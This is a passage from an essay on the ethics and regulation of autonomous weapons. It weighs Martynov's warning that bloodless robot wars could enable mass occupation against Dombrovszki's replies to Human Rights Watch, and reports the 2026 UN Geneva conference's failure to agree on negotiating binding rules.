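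Martynov says that the utilitarian analysis overlooks these consequences. That is true of an analysis that counts only deaths, but Bentham's calculus also includes fear, detention and years under guard. Suppose, for illustration, that a war between human armies kills 10,000 people and the occupation that follows does as much harm as another 2,000 deaths, for a total of 12,000. If harmless robots fight the war instead, only the harm of the occupation remains, equal to 2,000 deaths. A utilitarian should then prefer the robots unless they make such wars more than six times as common. If the occupations also last three times as long and do three times the harm, each does harm equal to 6,000 deaths, and the robots are worse once they make wars more than twice as common.

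A utilitarian can include the harms Martynov fears in the calculation, and might even agree with him. His remaining criticism is practical. He calls the risks unpredictable, and nobody knows how much more common such wars would be. Casualties are easier to count, and parliaments and newspapers pay attention to them. In a war without deaths, the casualty figure would be zero however badly the people under occupation were faring.

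No war so far has confirmed the hypothesis. The robots reported from Libya attacked people. In Ukraine, both armies have used large numbers of drones, and a great many soldiers have still died.

### Autonomy, lethality and the case for a ban

Martynov's conclusion that autonomy is the main problem doesn't quite follow from his picture of bloodless war. Remotely controlled robots would also keep the attacker's soldiers safe, and if they could win without killing, war could start to turn into policing in the same way. Autonomy makes this worse in ways he does not mention in the abstract. Remote control needs operators, who cost money, get tired and may refuse to take part in a mass arrest. Autonomous robots could police a large population with very few people involved. Dombrovszki also thinks autonomy matters more than lethality, but his point is about definitions. An autonomous weapon need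 not be lethal, so he considers the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons" misleading.

Human Rights Watch proposed a pre-emptive ban in 2012, starting from the problem of robots killing people. According to Dombrovszki's summary, it argued that robots would be unable to tell combatants from civilians in difficult situations, such as when a soldier surrenders, a guerrilla wears no uniform or a civilian joins the fighting. It also argued that robots would be unable to judge how much force is proportionate, since that depends on context and is partly subjective. Dombrovszki answers that a self-driving car in a big city faces equally hard recognition problems, and that transponders, analysis of behaviour and limits on where and when a robot may operate would protect civilians. He regards proportionality as a calculation, which machines should do better than people. He admits that all this is speculation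 until somebody tests it.

The comparison with cars is weaker than he allows, because guerrillas try to pass for civilians, while cars rarely encounter pedestrians who disguise themselves. He says in a note that everyone in a war has an interest in a clear distinction between fighters and civilians, but his own summary of the Human Rights Watch report includes fighters who have the opposite interest. A machine can also calculate proportionality only after someone has decided how many civilian deaths a target such as a bridge would justify. Dombrovszki further argues that autonomous weapons would probably not endanger civilians because they would operate only in militarised zones, but this takes for granted a limit that Martynov expects to change.

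Better sensors and software might answer much of the Human Rights Watch case against these weapons, but they would strengthen Martynov's, because the more reliably robots avoid killing, the easier it becomes to use them on everybody. A treaty that dealt only with unlawful killing would not address the danger that most concerns him.

States are still far from a treaty on autonomous weapons. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, published on 12 November 2026, Human Rights Watch warned that failure to act at the coming UN conference in Geneva would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The conference was the seventh review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose member states decide by consensus. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The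 United States, Russia and Israel were against them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

Magnus Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. On 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open. They gave themselves two years to develop new rules. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross organisation that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Large arms producers resisted, as one would expect from Martynov's argument about military advantage. But nearly a hundred governments were ready to accept binding limits, so the word "inevitable" fits the policy of a few powerful states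 better than the technology.
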